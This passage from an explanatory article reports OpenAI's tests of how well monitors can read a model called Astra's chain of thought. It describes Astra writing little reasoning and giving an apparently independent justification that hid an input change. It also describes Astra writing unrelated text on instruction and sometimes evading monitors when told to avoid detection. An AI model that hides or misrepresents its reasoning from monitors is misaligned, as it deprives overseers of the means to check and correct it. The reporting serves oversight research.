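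OpenAI also found that the text Astra does write is less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In these tests, a second model, called the monitor, reads Astra's chain of thought and answers a question about what Astra did. For example, on a maths problem with few possible solutions, it might have to identify the steps Astra took. The score is higher when the monitor detects a behaviour that is present and when it doesn't report one that is absent. By the usual definition of this measure, a monitor that detects the behaviour in 80% of the cases where it occurs and correctly reports its absence in 90% of the others scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

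Monitors scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less reasoning, and more often wrote little or none. OpenAI attributes this to Astra having less tendency, and less need, to put its reasoning into words. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote at length, but not in every test. In one set of health questions, a deliberate change to the input shifted Astra's answers, but its written reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification. Monitors given only actions and final answers did better on Astra than on Sol, partly because Astra's answers cited the experimenters' changes more often.

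Astra also has much more control than Sol or GPT-5.5 over what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI gave the models instructions about their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. In one example, Astra was asked about an official's nickname and told to think about something else. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. This shows that the written reasoning can be unrelated to the answer. It doesn't show that Astra can do a long calculation without writing it down, because the question probably needed only recall.

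OpenAI reports that this increase in control is correlated with Astra's greater ability to work without written reasoning. The correlation doesn't establish a cause, since a generally more capable model might improve at both. It concerns control over the text, but less need to write would also help explain Astra's shorter chains. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't set Astra apart in this respect. This doesn't settle the dispute over looping, because it doesn't address whether architecture contributed to Astra's silent ability.

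When instructed to avoid detection in tests, Astra sometimes evaded monitors, but it could not hide its work on maths problems that required long written reasoning. This fits Jia and Mu's results on much smaller models. Written reasoning remains useful for oversight on tasks a model can't do without it, but the number of such tasks falls as models become able to do more without writing.

OpenAI is investigating ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly. Such a monitor could work even when the model writes nothing, but like a probe for 2x², it might detect information that the model doesn't use.
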